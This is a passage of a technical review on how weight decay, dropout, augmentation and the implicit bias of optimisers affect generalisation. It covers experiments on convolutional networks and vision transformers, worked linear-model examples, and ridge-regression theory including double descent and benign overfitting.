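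Newer experiments isolate the effect of weight decay. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, compared a plain ResNet-18 baseline with a version trained with weight decay (λ = 0.0005) and a version trained with random crops and rotations. They used ten random seeds, and for each seed every version started from the same weights and received the images in the same order.

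| Data set | Baseline | Weight decay only | Augmentation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72.0% | 72.1% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.0% | 52.1% | 69.7% |

Weight decay did not improve accuracy by a statistically significant amount on either set. This is cleaner evidence than the 2018 ablations, but the baseline is weak. WRN-28-10 reached 89.56% on CIFAR-10 with neither regularisation nor augmentation, so the ResNet-18 settings were probably far from the best. These runs also used only one decay strength, and none combined weight decay with augmentation.

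The techniques also differ on measures other than accuracy. On CIFAR-100, weight decay cut the calibration error (the mismatch between a network's confidence and how often it is right) from 0.220 to 0.099, while augmentation cut it only to 0.185. On TinyImageNet, a harder set of small photographs, augmentation shrank the generalisation gap from 49.6 points to 20.0 but raised test accuracy only from 50.3% to 50.8%. Most of the reduction in the gap came from a worse fit to the training data.

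### Less data and different depths

Hernández-García and König expected explicit regularisers to adapt poorly to new conditions, so they repeated the training on random subsets of the data and measured the share of its full-data accuracy that each network kept. With half the data and no augmentation, unregularised networks kept 88.11% on average and regularised ones 83.20%. With a tenth of the data, both kept about 58.7% without augmentation, but with light augmentation the unregularised networks kept 67.55% and the regularised ones 60.89%. They concluded that explicit regularisation is detrimental.

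The choice of measure weakens that conclusion. A network with a low score on the full data can keep a larger share of it and still be worse. The accuracies themselves, listed for All-CNN and WRN-28-10 on CIFAR, show a different pattern with a tenth of the data:

| Network and data set | No augmentation, both regularisers | No augmentation, neither | Heavier augmentation, both regularisers | Heavier augmentation, neither |
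|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-CNN, CIFAR-10 | 67.19% | 60.97% | 78.69% | 79.87% |
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 70.73% | 60.39% | 78.10% | 80.29% |
| All-CNN, CIFAR-100 | 33.77% | 26.05% | 38.34% | 39.85% |
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 34.11% | 23.65% | 38.93% | 41.44% |

Weight decay and dropout raised accuracy by 6 to 10 points without augmentation but lowered it by 1 to 2.5 points with heavier augmentation. This supports the claim that augmentation can replace them, but contradicts the claim that they do harm on their own when data are scarce. Without augmentation, the unregularised networks were more accurate than the regularised ones only when trained on 1% of the data (500 images). All-CNN then scored 38.89% on CIFAR-10 without weight decay and dropout and 27.53% with them.

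Changing the depth of All-CNN hurt accuracy more when the network was trained with weight decay and dropout. With light augmentation on CIFAR-10, the original 12-layer network reached 93.26% accuracy with or without them. Reducing it to 9 layers lowered accuracy to 82.02% with them and 90.02% without. Increasing it to 15 layers lowered accuracy to 85.04% with them but raised it slightly, to 93.46%, without.

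None of these experiments retuned the hyperparameters. This handicaps the unregularised networks on the full data, and the regularised ones on reduced data or at a new depth, because their decay strengths and dropout rates were chosen for a different problem. For example, dropout that suits a network of 1.3 million parameters may well be too strong for the 9-layer version, which has 374,000. The results therefore show that weight decay and dropout transfer badly without retuning, which matters to an engineer with little computing time, but they don't show how well retuned regularisers would have done.

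### Vision transformers

Hernández-García and König tested only convolutional networks, whose shared filters build in some of the symmetries of photographs. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other from the first layer, so it has to learn from data much of what is built into a convolutional network. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) reports that the developers of DeiT, a transformer trained on ImageNet without extra data, therefore considered extensive augmentation and strong regularisation essential.

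Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) tested the trade-off in *How to train your ViT?* by training transformers of 5.8 million to 307 million parameters, and some hybrids with convolutional layers, under 28 recipes. The recipes combined seven levels of augmentation, two strengths of weight decay, and either no dropout or 10% dropout with stochastic depth, which randomly skips whole layers during training. They trained on ImageNet and the larger ImageNet-21k, which has about 14 million images.

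On ImageNet, any augmentation or regularisation helped, and the right combination improved results about as much as ten times more data. On ImageNet-21k, where the same computing budget allowed only 30 epochs, almost all augmentation and regularisation hurt all but the largest models. With 300 epochs, they helped more models, though still not the smaller ones. Steiner and colleagues also compared each model's best recipe with dropout and stochastic depth against its best recipe without them, and on ImageNet-21k the two regularisers almost always made the best result worse. This comparison avoids much of the weakness of the 2018 design because each side could use the augmentation and weight decay that suited it.

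This result does not extend to weight decay, which was 0.03 or 0.1 in every recipe. Steiner and colleagues call a model unregularised if it has no dropout or stochastic depth. No recipe made up for a shortage of data in the largest model. Trained on ImageNet alone, the 307-million-parameter transformer reached 75.72% accuracy at best, while one with 86 million parameters reached 79.84%.

The best strength of augmentation can depend on the length of training, which undermines one of the advantages that Hernández-García and König saw in augmentation, that its best settings depend on the kind of image and hardly on the rest of the training set-up. In the most recent large study, *You May Be Running the Wrong Inception Crop*, Chou (2026) trained 522 transformers of about 22 million parameters on ImageNet with random cropping, which trains the network on a part of each picture and is stronger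 when smaller crops are permitted. With 30 epochs of training, a minimum crop of 25% of the picture gave 69.67% accuracy and a minimum of 2.5% gave 67.08%. With 300 epochs, the 2.5% minimum did better, at 79.80% against 78.86%. Chou suggests that stronger augmentation may delay memorisation, so that the best strength postpones it until the end of training. Augmentation thus needs retuning too when the length of training changes, as Steiner and colleagues also found for model size.

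In a smaller set of runs with an optimiser called Scion, Chou kept augmentation on and tried four weight decay strengths. The same value, 0.08, was best at all five training lengths. Halving it lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 1.2 points, and doubling it lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5. A well-augmented transformer therefore still gained from a well-chosen decay strength, but neither Chou nor Steiner and colleagues trained one with no decay at all, so these two studies don't show how much accuracy a retuned transformer would lose without it. Too much decay is clearly harmful. In preliminary runs on CIFAR-10 without augmentation, *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026) reports that small transformers were much more sensitive to decay strength than convolutional networks, and that their accuracy fell quickly when it was too high.

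Developers still combine these techniques. The ImageNet training recipe in *Advancing Vision Transformer with Enhanced Spatial Priors* (2026) uses several kinds of augmentation, weight decay of 0.05, and stochastic depth with a maximum rate that rises from 0.1 in the smallest model to 0.55 in the largest. Higher rates can make results worse, though. In *Growing to See* (2026), which trains transformers without labels, raising stochastic depth from 0.1 to 0.3 lowered both classification scores under both training strategies, although it improved estimates of scene depth under one of the strategies.

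## How gradient descent chooses among solutions that fit the data

Image classifiers generalise far better than chance without weight decay or dropout, so the optimiser and the architecture must favour some exact fits to the training data over others. In a linear model, a few lines of algebra show which fit gradient descent reaches and which part of it weight decay would change. For deep networks, the evidence consists of partial theorems and a few direct experiments.

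### The smallest exact fit

A linear model predicts w·x, the sum of the inputs after multiplying each by its weight. Under the squared-error loss ½(w·x − y)², the gradient for one example is the prediction error times the input, (w·x − y)x. Every step therefore adds a multiple of some training input to the weights. If the weights start at zero, they always remain a weighted sum of the n training inputs:

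w = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + αₙxₙ

Suppose a linear model has more weights than examples and no input is a linear combination of the others. Then exactly one weighted sum of the inputs, w, fits every label, and Zhang and colleagues point out that it has the smallest norm of all exact fits. Any other exact fit can be written as w + v, where v is nonzero and v·xᵢ = 0 for every training input xᵢ. Since w is a weighted sum of the inputs, v is also at right angles to w, so ‖w + v‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖v‖², which is larger than ‖w‖². The weights remain a weighted sum of the inputs during gradient descent from zero, so it reaches the minimum-norm solution even though the loss doesn't penalise large weights.

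Suppose gradient descent trains a linear model with two weights on a single example, x = (3, 4) and y = 25, with a learning rate of 0.02. The first step moves the weights from (0, 0) to (1.5, 2), which predicts 12.5. Each further step halves the remaining error, and the weights approach (3, 4). The weights (25/3, 0) also fit the example exactly, but their squared length is about 69, compared with 25 for (3, 4). On the new input (0, 1), the weights (3, 4) predict 4 and the weights (25/3, 0) predict 0.

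The solution that gradient descent reaches depends on the initial weights. The weights (4, −3) are at right angles to (3, 4), so they predict 0 for the training example, just as zero weights do. Starting there, gradient descent adds (3, 4) and stops at (7, 1), which fits the example exactly but predicts 1 for the input (0, 1). The (4, −3) part remains because the gradient always points along (3, 4). *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (2017) describes the general case as a "frozen subspace" of weights in which gradient descent does no learning, and concludes that low error on new data then requires small initial weights.

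Weight decay would remove the leftover (4, −3) component. At λ = 0.0005, it would halve that component about every 69,000 steps and lower the final prediction for the training example only from 25 to 24.9995. *Minnorm training* (2018) reports the same benefit in deep linear networks from a training algorithm that shrinks the frozen weights. Test error stopped depending on the size of the initial weights and eventually matched that of a network whose frozen weights the researchers had pruned by hand. In these models, weight decay can improve the result if training starts from large weights, but it does not help choose an exact fit if training starts from zero.

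### Small norm and good predictions

The coefficients α depend on the inputs only through their dot products, so a kernel method can replace each dot product with another measure of similarity and find α by solving a system of linear equations, one per training example. Zhang and colleagues used this method to fit training data exactly, with no penalty. On MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, they reached 1.2% test error in under three minutes on a workstation. When they first applied a wavelet transform, which picks out edges and textures, the error fell to 0.6%. Adding an L2 penalty improved neither result.

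On CIFAR-10, a kernel applied to raw pixels gave 46% test error. Using features from a convolutional network with 32,000 random, untrained filters reduced this to 17%, and adding an L2 penalty reduced it to 15%. The kernel model needed the penalty for its best result on CIFAR-10 but not on MNIST. The choice of features mattered far more than the penalty on both datasets.

Minimum norm does not explain why some features generalise better than others. On MNIST, a wavelet transform raised the norm of the solution from about 220 to 390 but halved the error. Norms for different features are hard to compare, though, because halving every feature would double the norm without changing any predictions. The norm is more informative when the features stay the same. Zhang and colleagues note that solutions built to generalise badly, for example by also fitting random labels on the test images, have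 much larger norms than the minimum. Even with the same features, the exact fit with the smallest norm can predict poorly if the labels are noisy.

### Other optimisers and architectures

The preference for a small L2 norm is specific to gradient descent on a plain linear model. Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues note in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (2017) that an optimiser that rescales the gradient may reach a different exact fit. In the example above, the gradients on the two weights are always in the ratio 3 to 4. Adam divides each gradient by its typical size, so both weights move by the same amount and end at about 3.57.

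The architecture can also change which solution gradient descent finds. Gunasekar and colleagues prove that if each weight is the square of an underlying parameter, gradient descent with tiny steps and tiny initial parameters favours the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights, provided the run converges to an exact fit. The model can make the same predictions as before, as long as the weights are not negative, but training on the same example now leads to a different solution.

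| Training method | Weights reached | Prediction for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from (0, 0) | (3, 4) | 4 |
| Gradient descent from (4, −3) | (7, 1) | 1 |
| Adam from (0, 0) | (3.57, 3.57) | 3.57 |
| Gradient descent on squared parameters, from near zero | (0, 6.25) | 6.25 |

All four solutions fit the training example exactly, so the example gives no reason to prefer one. If the true answer depends only on the second input, the solution in the last row is right. An implicit preference therefore helps only when it suits the data. *From Geometry to Generalization* (2026) makes the same point about optimisers, citing constructed problems on which gradient descent and adaptive methods fit the same training data but have very different test errors.

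### Classification and the largest margin

Classifiers are usually trained with the logistic loss or its multi-class extension, cross-entropy. For a label of +1 or −1, the logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−u)), where u is the label times w·x. This loss approaches zero as u grows but never reaches it. If some set of weights classifies every training example correctly, scaling up those weights always reduces the loss, so the weights grow without limit during training and never reach a final exact fit. Their direction does converge, however, and the predicted class depends only on that direction.

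Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that it converges to the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. After t steps the weights are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every example u ≥ 1, and ρ(t) is a remainder that grows much more slowly than log t. An example's pull on the weights shrinks roughly as e^(−u), so after long training almost all of the pull comes from the examples nearest the boundary. Soudry and colleagues also point to a 2004 result that an L2 penalty selects the same separator as its strength shrinks to zero. A vanishing penalty and no penalty thus lead to the same classifier.

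Because the weights keep growing, the starting point eventually stops mattering, unlike with squared error, but this can take a very long time. With the logistic loss, a single input (3, 4) labelled +1 and a learning rate of 0.02, gradient descent started at (4, −3) needs more than 10¹⁰⁸ steps before the part of the weights along the input is ten times as large as the perpendicular part left over from the start. Started at (0.04, −0.03), it needs about 27 steps. The size of the initial weights can therefore still matter in any training run of realistic length.

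The distance to the best separator falls in proportion to 1/log t, while the training loss falls as 1/t. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this is why further training can help after the training error reaches zero. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without regularisation. Between epochs 400 and 4,000, the norm of its last layer rose from 20.3 to 27.5 and the validation loss from 0.77 to 1.18, yet the validation error fell from 9.1% to 8.9%. The loss rose because larger weights make the remaining mistakes more confident. Stopping when the validation loss began to rise would have missed the later gain in accuracy, although that gain is only about 20 images in 10,000, too few to be sure it is real.

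The theorem covers linear models and some restricted cases of deep networks. *Position* (2026), a paper on how to test theoretical ideas, describes how Lyu and Li extended it in 2020 to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying every weight by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. They saw a smoothed measure of the margin keep growing in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR. But *From Geometry to Generalization* notes that such networks generally converge only to points that satisfy the first-order conditions for a maximum margin, and the margin at those points need not be the largest available.

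The L2-margin result for gradient descent does not carry over to language models trained with Adam. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) proves that Adam, without its small stability constant and with a decaying learning rate, favours a margin defined by the largest single weight instead of the L2 norm. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) shows that the favoured margin can change with the batch size, and constructs data sets on which Adam, using one example per step, converges to the L2 separator.

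### Low rank and the limits of norms

Matrix factorisation is one of the simplest models with more than one layer. It can fill in a table from some of its entries, for example by predicting film ratings from the few that each viewer has given. The model writes the table as a product W = W₂W₁, which makes it a two-layer network without nonlinearities. The rank of W is the number of independent patterns needed to build its rows, and each singular value measures the strength of one pattern. If the full table has low rank, a few patterns are enough to build its rows, so an algorithm that tends to find low-rank solutions can often recover the missing entries.

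Gunasekar and colleagues tried to recover 50-by-50 matrices of rank 2 from 300 measurements, using factors large enough to represent a matrix of any rank. Gradient descent with small steps, started near zero, recovered the matrices well without any penalty. They conjectured that gradient descent run this way converges to the exact fit with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values), and proved this for a special class of measurements.

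Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, found that adding layers strengthens gradient descent's tendency towards low-rank solutions. In a network of N layers, a singular value σ changes at a rate proportional to σ^(2 − 2/N). For the same gradient, a singular value of 0.01 grows 100 times more slowly than a value of 1 with two layers, and about 464 times more slowly with three. Strong patterns therefore grow while weak ones stay near zero. In experiments with few known entries, gradient descent reached solutions of lower effective rank than those that minimise the nuclear norm.

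Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, constructed a case in which a preference for low rank conflicts with minimising any norm. The task is to fill in the missing entry of a matrix with rows (?, 1) and (1, 0). Any number fits the data, and the usual norms are smallest when the entry is 0, but the matrix gets closer to rank 1 as the entry moves away from 0.

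The argument uses the determinant, which is the missing entry times the bottom-right entry, minus the product of the other two. The determinant is −1 in every exact fit, but a random start makes it positive half the time, and gradient descent with infinitely small steps cannot change its sign. When it starts positive, the missing entry times the bottom-right entry must stay above the product of the other two, which tends to 1 as the model approaches the known entries. When the bottom-right entry has fallen to 0.01, the missing entry must be about 100 or more. As the training loss goes to zero, the missing entry goes to infinity, and so does every norm of the matrix.

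If the known entry is a small non-zero number instead of 0, the missing entry no longer has to go to infinity, but the result can still have a norm far above the minimum. Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, also found counterexamples to the nuclear-norm conjecture. They argue that gradient descent on a two-layer factorisation, started from infinitely small weights, is equivalent to a greedy search for a low-rank fit.

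An L2 penalty on two factors amounts to a nuclear-norm penalty on their product, so in the two-by-two case it favours a missing entry of 0, while gradient descent alone can drive that entry towards infinity. Weight decay therefore does not simply strengthen the existing bias of gradient descent. Which bias gives better predictions depends on whether the true table has low rank or small entries.

### Starting deep networks from a bad place

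The (4, −3) example has a counterpart in deep networks. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, made several copies of each training image, blanked out some pixels at random, and gave every copy a random label. They trained a network to fit these labels, then started ordinary training on the true labels from the resulting weights. The table shows the test accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs, for each combination of L2 penalty, momentum and augmentation.

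| Added to plain SGD | Random start | Bad start |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| L2 penalty | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| Augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| L2 penalty and momentum | 89.1% | 88.9% |
| Augmentation and momentum | 93.4% | 92.8% |
| Augmentation and L2 penalty | 94.7% | 94.2% |
| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Plain SGD fitted the true labels perfectly from both starts, but its test accuracy was 29 points lower from the bad start. From there, the weights moved a distance of only 0.21 times their final size, compared with 12.4 times when all three additions were on. The second ratio is so large because the weights in that run shrank to less than a tenth of their starting size. Liu and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisation matters far more than researchers had thought, because it changes the path of training as well as the choice among exact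 fits.

The momentum row weakens that conclusion. Momentum is part of the optimiser, not a regulariser, yet adding it alone recovered almost all of the lost accuracy. At the setting of 0.9 used here, momentum builds up to steps about ten times larger. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that unusually large learning rates might also rescue plain SGD, but they did not retune the learning rate for each combination. Nobody starts real training from weights fitted to random labels, and even 56% accuracy is far above the 10% expected by chance, so these results do not show that networks need a regulariser to generalise at all.

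The random-start column is better evidence about ordinary training. The L2 penalty added 2.5 points of accuracy with plain SGD and nothing with SGD plus momentum, but when augmentation was added to momentum, the penalty raised accuracy from 93.4% to 95.3%. This network therefore needed the penalty for its best result at these settings, whereas the CIFAR networks that Hernández-García and König trained with strong augmentation did about as well without weight decay and dropout.

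### Full-batch training

Many researchers credited the noise from SGD's random batches with leading networks to solutions that generalise. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (*Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, 2021) tested this by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, computing the gradient over all 50,000 training images at every step.

| Training procedure | Steps | Validation accuracy |
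|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, otherwise the same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Longer training, new learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Also limiting the length of each gradient | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Also a gradient penalty and a doubled learning rate | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| Also smaller blocks in the penalty | 3,000 | 95.68% |

The penalty comes from earlier analyses of SGD, which found that its steps approximately follow the gradient of a modified loss:

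L(w) + (η/4) × the average over batches of ‖∇L_B(w)‖²

Here L is the ordinary training loss and ∇L_B is the gradient from one batch B. Full-batch descent drives the overall gradient towards zero, but the gradients of separate batches can still be large and cancel out. The added term makes each batch's gradient small. Geiping and colleagues computed this term over fixed blocks of images, so it introduced no randomness. When they added the same penalty to ordinary SGD, accuracy barely changed (95.81%), as expected if SGD already had this effect.

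Most of the 20-point gap came from optimisation rather than regularisation. Longer training and limits on the gradient recovered 18 points, and the penalty with its larger learning rate recovered the last two. These runs still used random augmentation, but this randomness was not essential either. With ten fixed altered copies of each image and no randomness, full-batch training reached 95.11%, compared with 95.20% for SGD on the same copies.

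Geiping and colleagues' experiment shows that networks can generalise without batch noise, and that an explicit penalty can reproduce the effect of an implicit one. It does not show that networks can reach this accuracy without explicit regularisers, because the gradient penalty is itself one, and training also used weight decay of 0.0005 throughout, which interacts with SGD's noise.

### Random fits without gradient descent

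A more drastic test replaces gradient descent with "guess and check", in which a program draws random weights until the network fits the training data. If such random fits generalise, the architecture explains more of the generalisation than the optimiser does. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) describes conflicting experiments. Chiang and colleagues found that random fits did about as well as gradient descent, while Peleg and Hein found that they did worse, especially in wide networks, and pointed to confounding factors in the earlier tests.

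Alexander and colleagues proved how well randomly drawn weights that fit the data generalise in matrix factorisation. As the network gets wider, these random fits get worse until they do no better than weights drawn without using the data. With no nonlinearity and suitably normalised weights, the fits improve with depth until they recover the true matrix. Gradient descent generalised well in their experiments at every width and depth, so wide, shallow factorisations need gradient descent to generalise, while very deep ones may not.

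For networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove a more favourable result. Suppose a small network of width w and depth d explains the data. Then a larger network of width W and depth D, drawn at random from all those that fit n training examples, makes errors at a rate of at most about

wdWD / n

leaving out logarithms and factors for the number of inputs and outputs. A large network can reproduce the small one in an enormous number of ways, so settings that generalise take up far more of the space of exact fits than settings that do not. The bound is still too loose for most practical cases. If a network of width 10 and depth 3 explains the data and the trained network has width 1,000 and depth 10, the bound on 50,000 examples is 6, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The random draws also come from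 a bounded range of weights, which is itself a mild limit on their size, although the bound depends on that range only through a logarithm.

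## When a penalty beats an exact fit in linear models

The smallest exact fit, which gradient descent reaches from zero weights, can predict badly when the labels contain noise, because it fits the noise along with the signal. For linear models, statisticians can calculate how an L2 penalty would change accuracy. The penalty can help greatly, make almost no difference or reduce accuracy, depending on the number of parameters, the amount of noise and how the inputs vary.

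### Ridge regression

Ridge regression is linear regression with an L2 penalty. Given n examples and p weights, it minimises

(1/2n) Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)² + (λ/2)‖w‖²

As λ shrinks to zero, the result approaches the minimum-norm solution. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, calculated the error of both methods as a function of γ = p/n, the number of parameters per example. In their simplest case the inputs are uncorrelated and have unit variance, and each label is β·x plus noise of variance σ². The true weights β have squared length r². The excess risk is the expected squared difference between the model's prediction and β·x on a new input, which leaves out the noise that no model could predict. For γ above 1, and with n and p both large, the excess risk of the minimum-norm fit is

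r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1)

The r² term is the error from missing part of the signal. The minimum-norm fit is a weighted sum of the n training inputs, so on average it can capture only a fraction n/p of the squared length of β. The σ² term is the error from fitting the noise, and it grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

The best penalty is λ = σ²γ/r², so noisier labels, a weaker signal or more parameters per example all call for stronger regularisation. With that λ, the formula for the excess risk simplifies to

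(r²/2γ) × [√((1 − γ + λ)² + 4γλ) − (1 − γ + λ)]

The table applies these formulas to a model with 500 parameters, r² = 1 and σ² = 0.25. When γ < 1, an exact fit generally does not exist, and the unpenalised risk is σ²γ/(1 − γ).

| Examples | γ | Excess risk without a penalty | Best λ | Excess risk with the best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.18 |
| 556 | 0.9 | 2.25 | 0.225 | 0.35 |
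| 455 | 1.1 | 2.59 | 0.275 | 0.43 |
| 250 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.93 | 2.5 | 0.92 |

At γ = 1.1, the lost signal contributes 0.09 to the unpenalised risk and the noise contributes 2.5. The best penalty cuts the total risk to about a sixth. At γ = 10, the lost signal contributes 0.90 and the noise only 0.03, and the best penalty lowers the total by less than 1%. The penalty therefore helps most when parameters barely outnumber examples.

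A model that always predicts zero has an excess risk of r², which is 1 here. At γ = 10, neither fit does much better than that, because 50 examples give little information about 500 equally important weights. At γ = 1.1, the unpenalised fit does far worse than predicting zero, so this model generalises only with the penalty. Hastie and colleagues show that the minimum-norm fit beats predicting zero only if γ exceeds r²/(r² − σ²), which is 4/3 in this example. If the noise is at least as strong as the signal, the minimum-norm fit does not beat predicting zero at any γ above 1.

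The trouble near γ = 1 comes from directions in which the training inputs hardly vary. The singular value s measures how much they vary along a direction. The minimum-norm fit multiplies the matching part of the labels by 1/s, and ridge regression multiplies it by s/(s² + nλ). With 455 examples and 500 parameters, the singular values range from about 1 to 44, and the best nλ is 125. Ridge regression therefore shrinks the minimum-norm fit by about 6% in the strongest direction and by a factor of about 126 in the weakest, where the matching part of the labels is mostly noise.

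When parameters far outnumber examples, the minimum-norm fit is already small, so a penalty has little left to correct. The fit's squared length is about r²/γ + σ²/(γ − 1), which is 3.4 at γ = 1.1 parameters per example and 0.13 at γ = 10, compared with 1 for the true weights.

In practice r² and σ² are unknown, but an engineer can choose λ by leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each example with a model trained on all the others. Hastie and colleagues prove that for uncorrelated inputs, the λ chosen this way does as well as the best λ when the data set is large.

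### Double descent and how a tuned penalty removes it

An unpenalised model can get worse with more data. In the table, going from 250 to 455 examples raises its excess risk from 0.75 to 2.59, and the risk falls again only once the examples clearly outnumber the parameters. The same peak appears when the data stay fixed and the model grows. Test error first follows the textbook U-shaped curve, peaks where the model can just fit the training data, and then falls again. Belkin and colleagues named this pattern double descent.

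The second descent does not always reach a lower error than the first. When the inputs are uncorrelated and the model includes every relevant one, the lowest risk always occurs below γ = 1. If the model includes only some of the relevant inputs, adding more also improves the approximation, and the lowest risk can occur above γ = 1. In one such example, Hastie and colleagues found that ridge regression with the best penalty did best near γ = 1, where the unpenalised fit does worst. A model size near γ = 1 can therefore suit an engineer who tunes a penalty, but not one who relies on the minimum-norm fit.

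Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, prove that a well-tuned penalty removes the peak when the inputs are uncorrelated and Gaussian. With the best λ, the expected test error is σ² plus the average of

Σᵢ σ² / (sᵢ² + pσ²/r²)

over random training sets, where the sum runs over all p directions and sᵢ is zero for any direction that the data do not cover. Adding an example can raise the singular values but cannot lower them, so no term in the sum can grow. More data therefore never hurts, for any true weights and any number of parameters and examples. The best nλ is the same at every sample size (125 in the example above), and larger penalties also avoid the peak. A similar proof shows that larger models are never worse when the model sees a random projection of the inputs and each size has its own best penalty.

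The guarantee fails for some other kinds of data. Nakkiran and colleagues constructed a case with two weights. With probability 0.98 the input is (1, 0) and the answer is 1, and with probability 0.02 the input is (0, 1) and the answer is 20 or −20 at random. The expected error of ridge regression with the best λ rises from below 8.157 with one example to above 8.179 with two. The same λ applies to both weights, although the first needs no penalty and the second needs an infinite one. The rise is tiny, and about 8 of the error is unavoidable noise, but it shows that more data can increase the error even with a single tuned penalty.

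Nakkiran and colleagues also trained five-layer convolutional networks of different widths on CIFAR-100, with cropping and mirroring. Test error showed double descent when weight decay was absent or too weak, but was "largely monotonic" with the best decay strength at each width. No one strength was best for every width, so an engineer who tunes weight decay on a small network and then enlarges it may still hit the double-descent peak. Tuned weight decay also makes performance improve steadily with size in language models trained repeatedly on limited data. These results concern how to get the best performance, not whether networks generalise at all. Nakkiran and colleagues leave open why large networks in practice often improve steadily with more data even without carefully tuned regularisation.

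### When fitting the noise does little harm

Exact fits do poorly in the uncorrelated case because every direction matters equally. A model with enough parameters to dilute the noise then has too many to learn the signal from the available examples. Real inputs usually vary much more in some directions than in others, which can let a model dilute the noise and still learn the signal.

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when the minimum-norm solution can fit noisy labels exactly and still predict almost as well as the best linear model. This is benign overfitting. The answer depends on the variances v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ … of the inputs along their principal directions. After setting aside the k strongest directions, they measure how many remain in two ways:

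qₖ = (vₖ₊₁ + vₖ₊₂ + …) / vₖ₊₁

Rₖ = (vₖ₊₁ + vₖ₊₂ + …)² / (vₖ₊₁² + vₖ₊₂² + …)

If the remaining variances are all equal, both measures equal the number of remaining directions, and if a few directions dominate, both are much smaller. Let K be the smallest k for which qₖ is at least a constant times n. Up to constant factors, fitting the noise then adds an excess risk of

σ²(K/n + n/R_K)

Overfitting is benign if this quantity is small and q₀, the total variance divided by the largest variance, is also small compared with n. In other words, a few strong directions must carry most of the signal, and very many weak directions must absorb the noise. New inputs vary little along any weak direction, so the noise stored there hardly changes the prediction.

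Suppose there are 1,000 examples, 10 directions of variance 1 and 100,000 directions of variance 0.0001. Then q₀ is 20, K is 10 and R_K is 100,000, so the noise adds only about 0.02σ² to the error, leaving out constants. With 10,000 directions of equal variance instead (the γ = 10 case above), the noise would also do little harm, but q₀ would be ten times the number of examples and the fit would lose nine-tenths of the signal.

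With infinitely many directions whose variances do not depend on n, overfitting is benign only if the variances decay at almost exactly one rate. If the variance of direction k is proportional to 1/(k^α × ln(k + 1)^β), overfitting is benign only for α = 1 and β > 1. Bartlett and colleagues find a much wider range when the number of directions is finite. The variances may then fall quickly, provided that every direction also has a little extra variance, the directions far outnumber the examples, and the total extra variance is small compared with n but not exponentially small.

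Overparameterisation is thus part of the reason the unpenalised fit works, rather than a danger the penalty must offset. Under these conditions, a penalty can improve the result very little, if at all. However, the analysis covers the L2 norm, and other optimisers and architectures favour other norms. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) extends the theory to some of these and finds that benign overfitting can depend strongly on whether the inputs are Gaussian, even for the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights.

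### Why the best penalty can be zero or negative

Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2020), in *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data Can Be Zero*, found a real case where a penalty did not help. They predicted ten clinical measurements in 64 rats from the activity of 3,116 genes. With 50 genes chosen at random, ridge regression had a clear best penalty above zero, and smaller penalties led to overfitting. With all 3,116 genes, the smallest penalty they tried gave the lowest error for five of the ten measurements and came close to the lowest for four others.

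Their explanation is that many weak inputs act as a penalty. In the earlier example, the one training input is (3, 4), the answer is 25, and the minimum-norm weights are (3, 4). Adding 1,000 random inputs of variance 0.005 each raises the squared length of the training input from 25 to about 30. The minimum-norm fit multiplies the enlarged input by 25/30, so the original two weights become about (2.5, 3.33). Ridge regression with λ = 5 on the original two inputs gives the same weights. The enlarged model still fits the training example exactly, because the random inputs supply the missing part of the answer. On a new example, the random inputs' contributions nearly cancel, so the model's predictions are close to those of the ridge model.

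Kobak and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If the added inputs have a total variance of λ, the minimum-norm fit approaches ridge regression with a penalty of λ as the number of added inputs grows. This λ is n times the one used above because it applies to the summed squared error rather than the average. The effect resembles the earlier equivalence between input noise and an L2 penalty, except that here the noise is in separate inputs.

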